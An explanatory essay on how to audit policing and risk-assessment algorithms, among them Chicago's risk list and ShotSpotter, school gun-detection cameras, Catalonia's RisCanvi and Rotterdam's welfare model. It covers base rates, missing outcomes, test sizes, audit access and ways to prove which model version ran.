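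Chicago's Strategic Subject List, the source of the risk scores that police cited in arrest reports, had this problem. Its first version, which police received in 2013, predicted who would be killed. It counted a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests, either directly or through one other person (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). Later versions did not distinguish likely victims from likely attackers, who need very different visits from the police.

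The later versions also treated arrests as proof of guilt. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) points out that an arrest could raise someone's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, including people arrested for minor traffic offences. Although the program was intended partly to protect likely victims, a gunshot victim with no arrests got no score, because the department gave unique record numbers only to people it had arrested.

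Using convictions instead of arrests would remove some of these errors, but convictions take time, so the scores would be out of date. The inspector general recommended counting both, with different weights. An auditor can measure how much the choice matters by removing the dismissed arrests, recalculating the scores and seeing whose scores change. Chicago's police could not have done this themselves because, as late as August 2019, they had not received the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which had built it and calculated the scores.

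The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an even looser target. According to Purves, Davis and Gilbert in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, it gave people points if they had been arrested for or suspected of certain crimes, and more points if they appeared in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. A shopkeeper with one old arrest could have raised his score by reporting thefts.

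### Whose outcomes are missing

When police search a man, they learn whether he has a gun, but they don't find out whether the people they let walk past have one. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the people someone chose to act on. A model trained on search results has data only on people whom police already found suspicious. An audit that examines only alerts can be misleading for the same reason, because it leaves out every threat the model missed.

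Missing outcomes can reverse a finding about racial bias. Imagine that police encounter 200 white people and 200 Black people, and have strong grounds to stop half of each group and weak grounds to stop the other half. They stop everyone they have strong grounds to stop, but on weak grounds they stop only the Black people. They use force on 20 of the white people and 30 of the Black people. Their records will show force in 20% of stops of white people and 15% of stops of Black people, although among everyone encountered, Black people were one and a half times as likely to suffer it.

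Knox, Lowe and Mummolo explain in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that if police discriminate in choosing whom to stop, records that begin with the stop can understate or hide discrimination in what follows. An auditor who compared a model's scores with such records might wrongly conclude that the model was fair. Correcting this requires information about encounters that did not lead to a stop, but police seldom record them.

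Past use of a system can distort the records further. If police patrol one of two equally dangerous neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and a model trained on arrests will send them back. Purves and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect". They suggest emergency calls as an alternative data source, because these come from residents. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a longer version of their paper, cautions that in Delhi wealthier people may call more often and give details the software can use more easily.

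The ratchet effect is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of its strength. Purves and colleagues found only one published study of whether PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, affected racial disparities in arrests, and that study found no statistically significant effect. They also note that developers and police often deny researchers access. In Los Angeles, where police used PredPol for almost a decade, an official audit found that officers had recorded their time in the forecast areas inconsistently. Without a reliable record of that time, an auditor can't tell whether arrests rose because crime increased or because police patrolled more.

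Auditors can fill some of these gaps with data that does not depend on the system. Hospital records include shootings that police never heard about. For a gun detector, they can also review a random sample of video that raised no alert, although guns are so rare that this will mostly reveal errors in common situations. Staged tests with real or replica weapons are a better way to count misses.

An auditor can find other faults in the data without any special method. Chicago's inspector general found records of crimes by people who had already died, and people with more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small percentage of people. A more general fault was that nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so an officer who looked someone up in late 2018 saw a prediction more than two years old.

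### Why an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real threats. Suppose a hypothetical detector examines 1,000,000 scenes, of which 10 contain a real threat. It detects 95% of the threats and raises a false alert on only 0.1% of the harmless scenes. Despite these impressive rates, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts and only 9 or 10 correct ones.

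On average, the detector catches 9.5 of the 10 threats. It also raises about 1,000 false alerts, which is 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless scenes. The share of alerts that are right is therefore:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless scene in a thousand, but threats are so rare that fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. If 1,000 of the million scenes had contained a threat, almost half the alerts would have been correct.

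A vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1% for this product, and a critic could truthfully say that 99% of its alerts were false. An audit has to report both figures, along with the share of threats missed. It should also report them at several thresholds, since a higher threshold reduces false alerts and increases misses. These invented figures show the exchange for the same million scenes:

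| Threshold | Threats detected | Threats missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 8 | 2 | 100 | 7% |
| Very high | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold avoids 900 false alerts but misses 1.5 more threats, or one more for every 600 false alerts avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what follows an alert. Saunders and colleagues observe that false alerts matter less when the response is harmless and inexpensive, but become a huge problem when it is invasive. A school that has a guard look at a live camera could accept the medium threshold, but a school that sends armed officers straight to the corridor could not easily defend it.

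Human review reduces the number of false alerts but does not solve the problem. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of flagged objects. If reviewers rejected the same share of the 1,000 false alerts at the medium threshold, 40 would remain. Even if they approved every real threat, four out of five alerts reaching the school would still be false.

The auditor must also say what counts as one case. A false-alert rate per video frame can sound tiny even when a school receives false alerts every week. Matthews reports that Baltimore County connected its software to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera raised one false alert a year, the county would receive about 19 a day. A school board would learn more from the number of false alerts per camera per month than from a percentage of frames.

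San José, California, has published unusually clear figures for a gunfire detector made by Flock Safety. Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* reports 123 alerts in the first four months of a trial. The city confirmed 50% as gunfire, found 34% to be false, and could not settle the other 16%. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, the city confirmed 81% of alerts as gunfire and found 7% to be false, with 12% undetermined.

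Reporting the undetermined alerts separately was good practice because it shows the uncertainty in the share of correct alerts, which was between 81% and 93% after the recalibration. But these percentages describe only sounds that raised an alert. The recalibrated sensors might also have missed more real gunfire. To find out, the city would need to count the gunshots that raised no alert.

### How many trials are enough

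A detector that makes no mistakes in a short test may still make them regularly in use. If its true rate of false alerts is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model produces no false alerts in n independent trials on harmless scenes, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its false-alert rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 300 trials without a false alert therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a false alert, or about 47,000 with one. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would produce about 100 false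 alerts in a million harmless scenes.

The requirement applies separately to each group the claim covers. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for four ranges of skin tone in three kinds of lighting, an auditor would need 12 sets of 30,000 trials, or 360,000 in all. A test of 30,000 pictures might include only 200 of dark-skinned hands in a dim corridor, which would show at best that the rate in those conditions is below 1 in 67.

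The trials must also be independent. A student who walks past a camera for ten seconds may appear in hundreds of frames, but if the software misreads his umbrella in one, it will probably do so in many others. Because those frames are closer to one trial than to hundreds, thirty thousand frames from one corridor on one afternoon are still a small test.

Some useful tests need much less data. If the detector caught a gun in about 60 staged appearances without a miss, that would show that it misses no more than 5% in those conditions. Comparing its scores for the same object in hands of different skin tones also takes far fewer pictures than counting false alerts, because every picture yields a score, while false alerts are rare. This comparison would not measure the rate of false alerts, though.

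### What tests of gun-detection cameras show

Public evidence about gun-detection cameras falls well short of this standard. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* describes one of the few tests by a customer. In August 2022, the school district had armed officers walk in front of its cameras, starting before full daylight. One car park camera produced no detections. The tester found this understandable for a distant officer with a rifle, but asked why the software had also missed another officer who drew his weapon. A result like this helps a school decide where to put its cameras, but it doesn't establish how often the software misses guns in general. The software may also have changed a good deal since then.

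TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports on a more recent trial, in which Hempfield Area High School switched off Wi-AI, a detector from the company CurvePoint, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system. Mistakes are normal during training, which is a fair defence of the developer but doesn't justify acting on the alerts. The school's decision shows that it found the mistakes intolerable, but not how often they occurred.

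The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville raises the question of what counts as a miss. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, and Omnilert's software raised no alert about his pistol. The company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible and that "this is not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. The lawsuit over the shooting contrasts this with Omnilert's marketing, which promised "unparalleled reliability".

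Omnilert later gave Undark a narrower explanation, reported in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026): the gun did not appear in view of the cameras "running visual gun detection". The company now advises schools to enable the software on every eligible camera where feasible. If that explanation is right, a test of the model would record no error at Antioch, even though the school had no warning. An audit must therefore measure both how many visible guns the software misses and how much of the building it monitors.

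Vendors tend to publish their successes without their errors. ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections in a January 2026 release, *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth* (2026), which Police Magazine carried. That is evidence that the software can find guns outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show whether there were also 100 false alerts or 10,000, or whether "confirmed" means that an analyst saw a gun in the picture or that police found one. Omnilert likewise claims "a very high level of reliability" for its software when people verify the alerts.

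Customers do not always supply the missing numbers either. ZeroEyes issued the false alert about a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that the district, which pays $250,000 for the service, called it an effective deterrent but gave no figures on how many alerts were right. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with similar schools that lack the software. Undark found little or no real-world evidence that such systems have prevented shootings.

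Independent testers sometimes can't get the equipment. The ACLU reports that Evolv, which makes weapon scanners, refused to sell one to IPVM, a publication that tests security products. A vendor may reasonably worry that detailed results would show an attacker how to avoid detection, but it could still publish overall rates of false alerts and misses.

### Fifty thousand gunfire alerts in Chicago

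Auditors had far more cases to examine with Chicago's ShotSpotter alerts. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, covers January 2020 to May 2021. In that period, police responded to 50,176 alerts that the company's reviewers had confirmed as probable gunfire. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

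Dispatch records contain no outcome for 8,346 of the alerts. Leaving those out raises the share to 10.9%, and assuming all of them involved gun crimes would raise it to 25.7%. The analysts also kept about 8,400 alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates. The two numbers are so close that they may largely refer to the same alerts. If so, 10.9% would be the fairer figure, but the inspector general does not make that connection.

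According to WBEZ (2024), the MacArthur Justice Center had similarly found in an earlier analysis that nearly 86% of police deployments produced no formal report of any crime. The center's lawyers filed the analysis in support of a defendant challenging ShotSpotter.

None of these percentages is an accuracy rate, because someone can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, and officers may overlook a cartridge case in the dark. In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of a Gun-Related Crime* (2021), deputy inspector general Deborah Witzburg said that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value".

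ShotSpotter replied that its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). Both claims could be true, but if 97% of the alerts were real gunfire, police responded to about 48,700 shootings and recorded evidence of a gun crime at fewer than one in ten. To check the 97% figure, an auditor would need to know how the company learns of its mistakes. If it counts an alert as correct unless a customer complains, most of the thousands of visits where officers found nothing would count as successes.

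The inspector general also tried to find out whom police stopped because of the alerts. Analysts could match only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to stop reports, which recorded stops of 1,740 people. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but carried a different incident number. In about 80% of the matched cases, officers had written only the last five digits of the ten-digit incident number, and analysts had to reconstruct the rest. The true number of stops is therefore unknown, and the inspector general said the poor records obstructed meaningful analysis.

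The reports showed something the counts had not: officers used the general frequency of alerts in an area to help justify a stop or their conduct during it. They did so in 10 of a random sample of 72 unmatched reports. In one case, police approached a man in a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb, in an area known for its alerts, and patted him down but found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. The sample is too small to give a rate for the city, but it shows that false alerts could make a whole neighbourhood look more dangerous and so harm people who were nowhere near them.

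### What happened to people on Chicago's list

Audits of a risk score face a similar problem, because the prediction and the police response both affect the result. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List. For a year, they followed the 426 people on the list and a comparison group of people who had similar scores and arrest histories but were not on it.

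Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. People on it were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet more than 99% of them survived the year. This is the base-rate problem again, since a very small risk can stay small even after a huge increase. Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot or killed.

Being on the list appeared to make people more likely to be arrested for a shooting, by a factor of 2.88 after adjustment for differences between the groups. That estimate rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched comparison group, so a few more or fewer cases could change it considerably. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked through the list for suspects. If so, they were using a prediction about who might be killed to decide whom to investigate for shootings.

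Another possible explanation is that police attention provoked more violence. The researchers saw no convincing sign of this but could not rule it out, partly because the records gave no date for the shooting in four of the nine arrests. They also could not tell whether the list failed because its predictions were poor or because commanders had almost no guidance on how to use it. They did not test the model's validity.

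The developers replied that a newer version had correctly predicted involvement in gun violence for 29% of its top 400 people over 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but it isn't directly comparable with the first result because it covers a longer period and a broader outcome than death. The other 71% had no recorded involvement. By the time RAND published its evaluation, police said they were already using version 5, which nobody had evaluated. An agency can avoid this by waiting to use a new version until someone has tested it.

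### Following an alert to the person

Even a well-tested model can lead to unnecessary force if people misunderstand or distort its output. In Chicago, one district commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as gang members. An auditor could have found this misunderstanding with a short questionnaire and learned something about how officers might approach a person with a high score.

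The auditor can test reviewers by adding pictures of harmless objects to their queue without telling them which ones, and counting how many they approve. The queue should also contain pictures of real guns, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect mark. The pictures also need to be as ambiguous as the most convincing ones the software flags.

For dispatch, the auditor should compare the reviewer's verdict with what officers heard. At Kenwood, reviewers had cancelled the alert, but police went to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". A sample of dispatch recordings would show how often an uncertain alert reaches officers as a definite one. Training exercises could test whether officers are slower to draw their guns when a dispatcher describes the same alert as unconfirmed.

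Finally, an audit must measure the force officers use after an alert. Chicago's figures cover only part of this. Of the 1,056 ShotSpotter alerts that analysts matched to a stop, 825 led to at least one pat-down, 342 to a search and 152 to the recovery of a gun. More than five alerts led to a pat-down for every one that led to a gun. The published outcomes do not include handcuffing or pointing a firearm, so they would have left out most of what happened to Taki Allen. To count such cases, an agency would need its officers to record those actions with the alert's identification number.

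## How much can auditors prove without full access?

With limited access, auditors can prove that a system makes particular mistakes, but seldom that it makes no others. They can count handcuffings only if the agency hands over its records, and can test the model only if the vendor permits it. In Catalonia, auditors who worked from interviews and public data called a prison risk score unreliable. Another team read the source code and found that one threshold in the running system was 0.97, not the 3.20 given in the official document.

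### What each kind of access can settle

Outside researchers often have only query access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but not the model itself. The builder's staff may have white-box access, which lets them examine the code, parameters and internal computations, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains. An agency that buys a system falls in between. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this position "grey-box", because the agency has logs of what the system did but not the model. A police force can therefore often give an auditor past alerts and their outcomes even if the vendor refuses to cooperate, unless its contract forbids this.

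| What the auditor has | Questions it can settle | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public records and interviews | Did particular mistakes happen? Do the people affected know about the system? | How often does the system make mistakes? |
| Outcome data | How often was the system right in the recorded cases, and for which groups? | Why did it go wrong? What would it do in a new kind of case? |
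| Query access | Does this picture raise an alert? Does changing one detail alter the result? | What happens with inputs nobody has tried? |
| White-box access | What exactly does the system calculate, and with what threshold? | Do its alerts correspond to real danger? |
| Training data and development records | Who is missing from the data? Which faults did the developers know about? | How do officers use the output? |

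More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A vendor could show an auditor every parameter but withhold the training data, and a police force could hand over thousands of outcomes from a model it has never seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the most advanced AI models, treats data and documents as a separate kind of access and reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or see inside a model.

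*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least query access, because it yields evidence about the actual system and works however complicated the model is. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. One failed test proves that a fault exists, but passing every test doesn't prove how the system will handle the next input. The two positions are compatible, since query access can be the minimum for an audit and still be too little for strong assurance.

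White-box access is especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a picture of an umbrella scores 0.55, just below a threshold of 0.60, and an auditor wants to know how little would have to change for it to raise a false alert. With the parameters, the auditor can calculate the gradient, a list of how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Say the umbrella covers 2,000 pixels, and one step of brightness in any of them moves the score by about 0.00001. If the auditor changes every pixel by three steps, each in the direction that raises the score, the result is roughly:

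0.55 + (2,000 × 3 × 0.00001) = 0.61

The umbrella now raises an alert, although a person looking at the two pictures would probably see no difference. The auditor can compute the whole gradient in one calculation, whereas with query access alone, a simple method would be to change one pixel at a time and submit about 2,000 pictures. Casper and colleagues write that gradient methods find weaknesses in vision systems much more effectively than unguided searches. But the altered picture may never occur in a real corridor, so this test measures how fragile the score is, not how often the detector fails in use.

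### Two rules that pass the same test

An auditor cannot tell which rule a system follows even from perfect test results. A simple hypothetical gun detector registers only whether an object is dark, whether its outline is gun-shaped, and whether the person's arm is stretched out. It could follow Rule A, which raises an alert for a dark, gun-shaped object, or Rule B, which raises one for a dark object in an outstretched hand. An auditor stages four tests and approves the detector, and police later restrain a student.

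| Scene | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: black replica pistol, arm out | Alert | Alert |
| Test 2: black umbrella, arm down | No alert | No alert |
| Test 3: white telephone, arm out | No alert | No alert |
| Test 4: white hairdryer, arm down | No alert | No alert |
| The student: dark packet of crisps, arm out | No alert | **Alert** |

The rules give the same result on every test but different results for the student. If the school was running rule B, the auditor approved a detector that can send police after someone for holding out a snack.

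Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and the auditor tried four. A rule could either raise an alert or not for each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit the test results. Once the auditor knows that the student's picture raised an alert, they can eliminate rule A and seven others, which leaves eight.

A camera frame has millions of pixels, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. Testing is still worthwhile, because a model that handles thousands of varied scenes correctly will probably handle similar scenes correctly too. The 3/*n* limit on false alerts relies on this assumption and applies only to scenes like those in the test. A system may also behave differently during a test than in use.

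### One prison score, two audits

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risks prisoners pose, and judges see its conclusions when they consider parole. It covers general reoffending, violent reoffending, violence in prison, self-harm and breaking the terms of a sentence, for example by not returning from leave. Staff first assess most prisoners with a screening version that has ten risk factors, then use a full version with 43 for those who need further assessment.

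*Automating (In)Justice* describes an audit of RisCanvi that Eticas, an auditing organisation, carried out from the outside. Eticas interviewed prisoners and people who work with them, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors. It concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair and that the correlations between its risk factors were arbitrary. It also found that prisoners knew little about how the tool classified them, and that prison staff changed the result in fewer than 5% of cases.

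Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that the public data covered about 3,600 people released in 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who began work on RisCanvi with his University of Barcelona team in 2009, told her that the algorithm had changed substantially since then. He also defended it as a way to reduce mistakes in releasing prisoners. The Catalan justice department did not reply to her before publication.

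Dribia Data Research, a data company, could check Andrés Pueyo's claim because the prison authorities gave it internal documents and, in the second stage of its work, the source code. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) draws on 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners between 2010 and 2021. The code and documents show that Andrés Pueyo was partly right. In June 2019, RisCanvi began using a new type of model for general reoffending and for breaking a sentence, but for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm it still used the weights that his team had chosen in 2010.

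Those weights are easy to follow. To screen for violence in prison, RisCanvi adds 3 points each for a history of violence, earlier misconduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem, and 2 points for a lack of money. It subtracts 3 points if a court has convicted the prisoner. The threshold is 5. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and a lack of money scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which counts as low risk. An otherwise identical prisoner awaiting trial scores 5, which reaches the threshold.

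A defence lawyer could dispute any of those numbers without an expert, but only once they were disclosed. This part of RisCanvi was designed as an interpretable model, but prisoners could not see how it worked. Eticas could learn from interviews that prisoners did not understand the tool, which the source code would not have shown. But Eticas could not reliably tell from public data whether an odd pattern came from the rule or from the mix of people in the sample.

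Dribia Data Research also faced the identification problem when it rebuilt RisCanvi's ten algorithms from the official documents and compared their results with those on record. The mismatch over the thresholds of 0.97 and 3.20 appeared in the code for screening prisoners who might break the terms of their sentence. An auditor with only the documents would have studied a rule that the prisons were not using.

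After Dribia corrected that threshold, its versions still disagreed with the recorded risk levels in 0.32% to 7.99% of assessments, with the highest rate in the full assessment for self-harm. Dribia could not tell whether the software or the data caused the differences. It suggested a simulation environment where an auditor could follow each calculation step by step.

The evidence on performance partly supports both sides. A common measure, AUC, is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than one who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dribia obtained 0.65 to 0.68 for the two kinds of reoffending. In El País (2021), Castillo, a researcher with access to the algorithm, put the AUC at 0.7 and said that people judging from the same 43 items did about as well. RisCanvi was therefore better than chance, which counts against calling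 it arbitrary, but it made many mistakes. The full version gave a high rating to only 28% of people who later returned to prison for a violent offence, and to 10% of those who did not. At those rates, fewer than one in five people with a high rating returned for violence.

Dribia found no serious bias against women, foreigners or people under 30 in the full version, but it found some in the screening version, which missed later self-harm among women about 1.3 times as often as among men. Dribia counted a group as disadvantaged if its error rate was more than 1.2 times the comparison group's. A stricter limit would have produced more findings, so an auditor should publish the ratios as well as the verdict, as Dribia did.

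Dribia had access to the code but still lacked data and documentation. For reoffending after release, it had to calculate what the current algorithms would have predicted for people freed in 2015, apparently the same group that Eticas studied, because nobody had collected later outcomes in a usable form. It also found no record of how the developers had trained the newer model, so it could not check whether the data were sound. The software had no documentation of its own, and any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier.

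### A police score that nobody outside could test

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a violent partner is to attack again and to plan protection for the victim. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but took no action, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In 2021, Eticas began an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation. It used reverse engineering, working out how the system behaves from evidence visible outside it.

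Eticas could get only the data on VioGén that experts involved in the system had published, according to its account in the AI Incident Database. It reported that police accepted 95% of VioGén's scores and argued that the tool was in effect automated, although the ministry calls it a recommendation system.

Officers kept VioGén's score in 95% of cases, which is worrying but ambiguous. They may have deferred to the score, or they may have reached the same view themselves. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by having officers record their own estimate before they see VioGén's, or by checking what happened in the 5% of cases where they changed the score. Both methods need the ministry's cooperation.

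Public records can still prove individual failures. Desmarais mentions a *New York Times* investigation that found VioGén had given a low rating to a woman whose husband then murdered her. One such death is enough to justify an inquiry, but an auditor would need to know what happened to all the other women who received low ratings to judge how often those ratings are wrong.

### Rotterdam's model, without the outcomes

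Journalists at Lighthouse Reports got much further with a model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The people it flagged faced investigation instead of physical restraint, but the journalists' method would suit a police risk score equally well. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes almost two years of records requests across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam released the model itself.

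The city had used versions of the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some investigations led to home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model took in 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, and combined the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1.

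The journalists had records of nearly 13,000 people from the training data. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the range the journalists treated as high risk. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a high score 2.2 times as likely. When they changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man.

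Because each of the first two tests changed only gender or language skills, the model must have caused the difference. Past scores alone could not have proved this, since women and men on welfare differ in age, children and much else. The method can create profiles of unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The journalists set their high-risk cutoff at the top 10%, while the city investigated roughly the top 5% or fewer, but the journalists report similar results with other cutoffs.

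Age influenced the model's score more than any other factor, and young people received higher scores than older people. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, which likely made those scores less reliable. An auditor with the model but not the data could have found the higher scores but not this reason to distrust them.

Rotterdam withheld one column of data, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud in each case. Without it, the journalists could show that the model rated women as higher risk, but not that it was wrong about them more often. The city's own evaluation had found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random.

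In an unusually frank reply, the city accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It explained that it had changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It also confirmed that its code included a script to test for unequal treatment, which it had never used. It declined to give details of the replacement model it was developing.

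### Proving which version ran

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so auditors would need evidence that the model file they examine is the one that produced the disputed decision.

A **version fingerprint** is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code from a file of any size, and changing a single parameter in the file produces a completely different code. A vendor could register the fingerprint with an independent body whenever it releases a version, and the system could record it in the log of every alert. If a court ordered disclosure a year later, an auditor would compute the fingerprint of the file the vendor supplied and compare it with the one in the log.

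The fingerprint must cover the threshold and other settings as well as the parameters. RisCanvi could have used the same parameters with a threshold of 0.97 or 3.20 and given people different ratings. A match proves only that the vendor handed over the right file, because a careless or dishonest operator could log one version's fingerprint while running another.

**Sampling the live logs** can expose such a switch. The auditor picks past cases at random, runs their original inputs through the fingerprinted version and compares the results with the recorded ones. If the two versions disagree in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. For the same chance at a rate of 0.32%, the lowest that Dribia found, the auditor would need a sample of about 940.

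The sample should include scenes that raised no alert, or the auditor could overlook a version that misses more guns. A vendor that analyses trillions of frames cannot keep them all, but it could keep a small random share. Many systems lack even basic records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and missing logs among the main obstacles to AI audits.

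**Inspection in a secure facility** addresses the vendor's fear of leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that developers best protect their secrets by giving outsiders no access before release. Casper and colleagues argue that other industries manage this risk. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. An AI auditor could likewise use the full model on the vendor's premises without taking a copy.

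The auditor could also work remotely, sending tests for the vendor's computers to run on the real model. This is hard to make secure, because an auditor could use some results to reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Whether auditors work remotely or on site, they must be free to choose their own tests. The terms that Cybergenetics offered Pickett's experts would have protected the code but allowed almost no testing.

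### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a vendor show that a stated model produced an output without revealing the model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. If a picture is disputed, the vendor runs the model on it and computes a proof that the committed parameters produce the score from that picture. Anyone with the picture, the score and the commitment can then check the proof. A vendor that had secretly switched models would find it practically impossible to produce a valid proof.

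The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang reported a proof for an image model with 15 million parameters that took 88 seconds to generate and less than a tenth of a second to check. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) generated each proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Both were research prototypes, and later systems may well be faster.

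These figures rule out proving every frame of a live video. Each proof takes 88 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames a second would capture 2,640 frames. The pictures in the *zkCNN* test were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and a full camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels. A vendor could more realistically produce proofs only for alerts that led to a police response, perhaps a few a day.

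A valid proof would still leave most of an audit undone. A vendor could prove that a badly trained detector gave a packet of crisps a score of 0.83. The proof would not show that the training data were sound, that the threshold was sensible or that the picture came from the school's camera. It would be most useful where a vendor has a good reason to protect its model and the dispute is about which version ran. For simple sums like RisCanvi's, publishing the weights would be easier, and prisoners would learn far more from it.

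### Records that only a few people may see

Some of the data behind a threat-assessment model is unsafe to share with the public or most auditors. A court may have sealed a child's criminal record, a victim's file may include the address she fled to, and a police intelligence report may identify an informant.

Removing names does not always protect privacy. Dribia Data Research replaced prisoners' identity numbers with codes computed by MD5, an older hashing method. Unless the auditor mixes in a secret value, someone who knows the format of the numbers can compute the code for every possible number and look for matches. Rotterdam refused to release its training data on privacy grounds and sent journalists charts instead, but the file mistakenly included real rows of data, without names or postcodes. The journalists used these records for their tests, stored them securely under a strict access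 policy, and decided to delete them after publication.

A cleared auditor, whom the authorities have vetted to read restricted files, can use the real records to compare scores with outcomes, look for false entries and publish overall error rates. But a person whom police restrained would have to take the findings on trust, because the auditor could not show the evidence to that person or to a defence lawyer. In police intelligence, the auditor could confirm that an informant's report exists and raised someone's score, but might be unable to find out whether the report was true.

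The authorities also decide who gets clearance. Eticas offered the Spanish ministry a confidential audit of VioGén, so the need to protect victims' files does not fully explain why none took place. If an independent body had a legal right to appoint auditors, the agency being audited would have less discretion.

The journalists in Rotterdam created synthetic data with a program that learned the patterns in the training data and generated records of fictitious people that resembled the real ones. They had to discard 137 rows that broke one of the city's rules about which facts can occur together. The remaining rows had a similarity score of 85.58%, and most of the tests gave similar results on the synthetic and training data.

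One result, however, reversed in the synthetic data. Women were more likely than men to receive a high score in the real training data, but slightly less likely in the synthetic data. Changing only a person's gender still raised women's scores in both. An outsider with only the synthetic records would have been right about how the model treated gender but wrong about which gender received high scores more often in the training data. Synthetic data is also weak on rare cases, because a program given records of 52 young people has no information about what the missing 800 or so were like.

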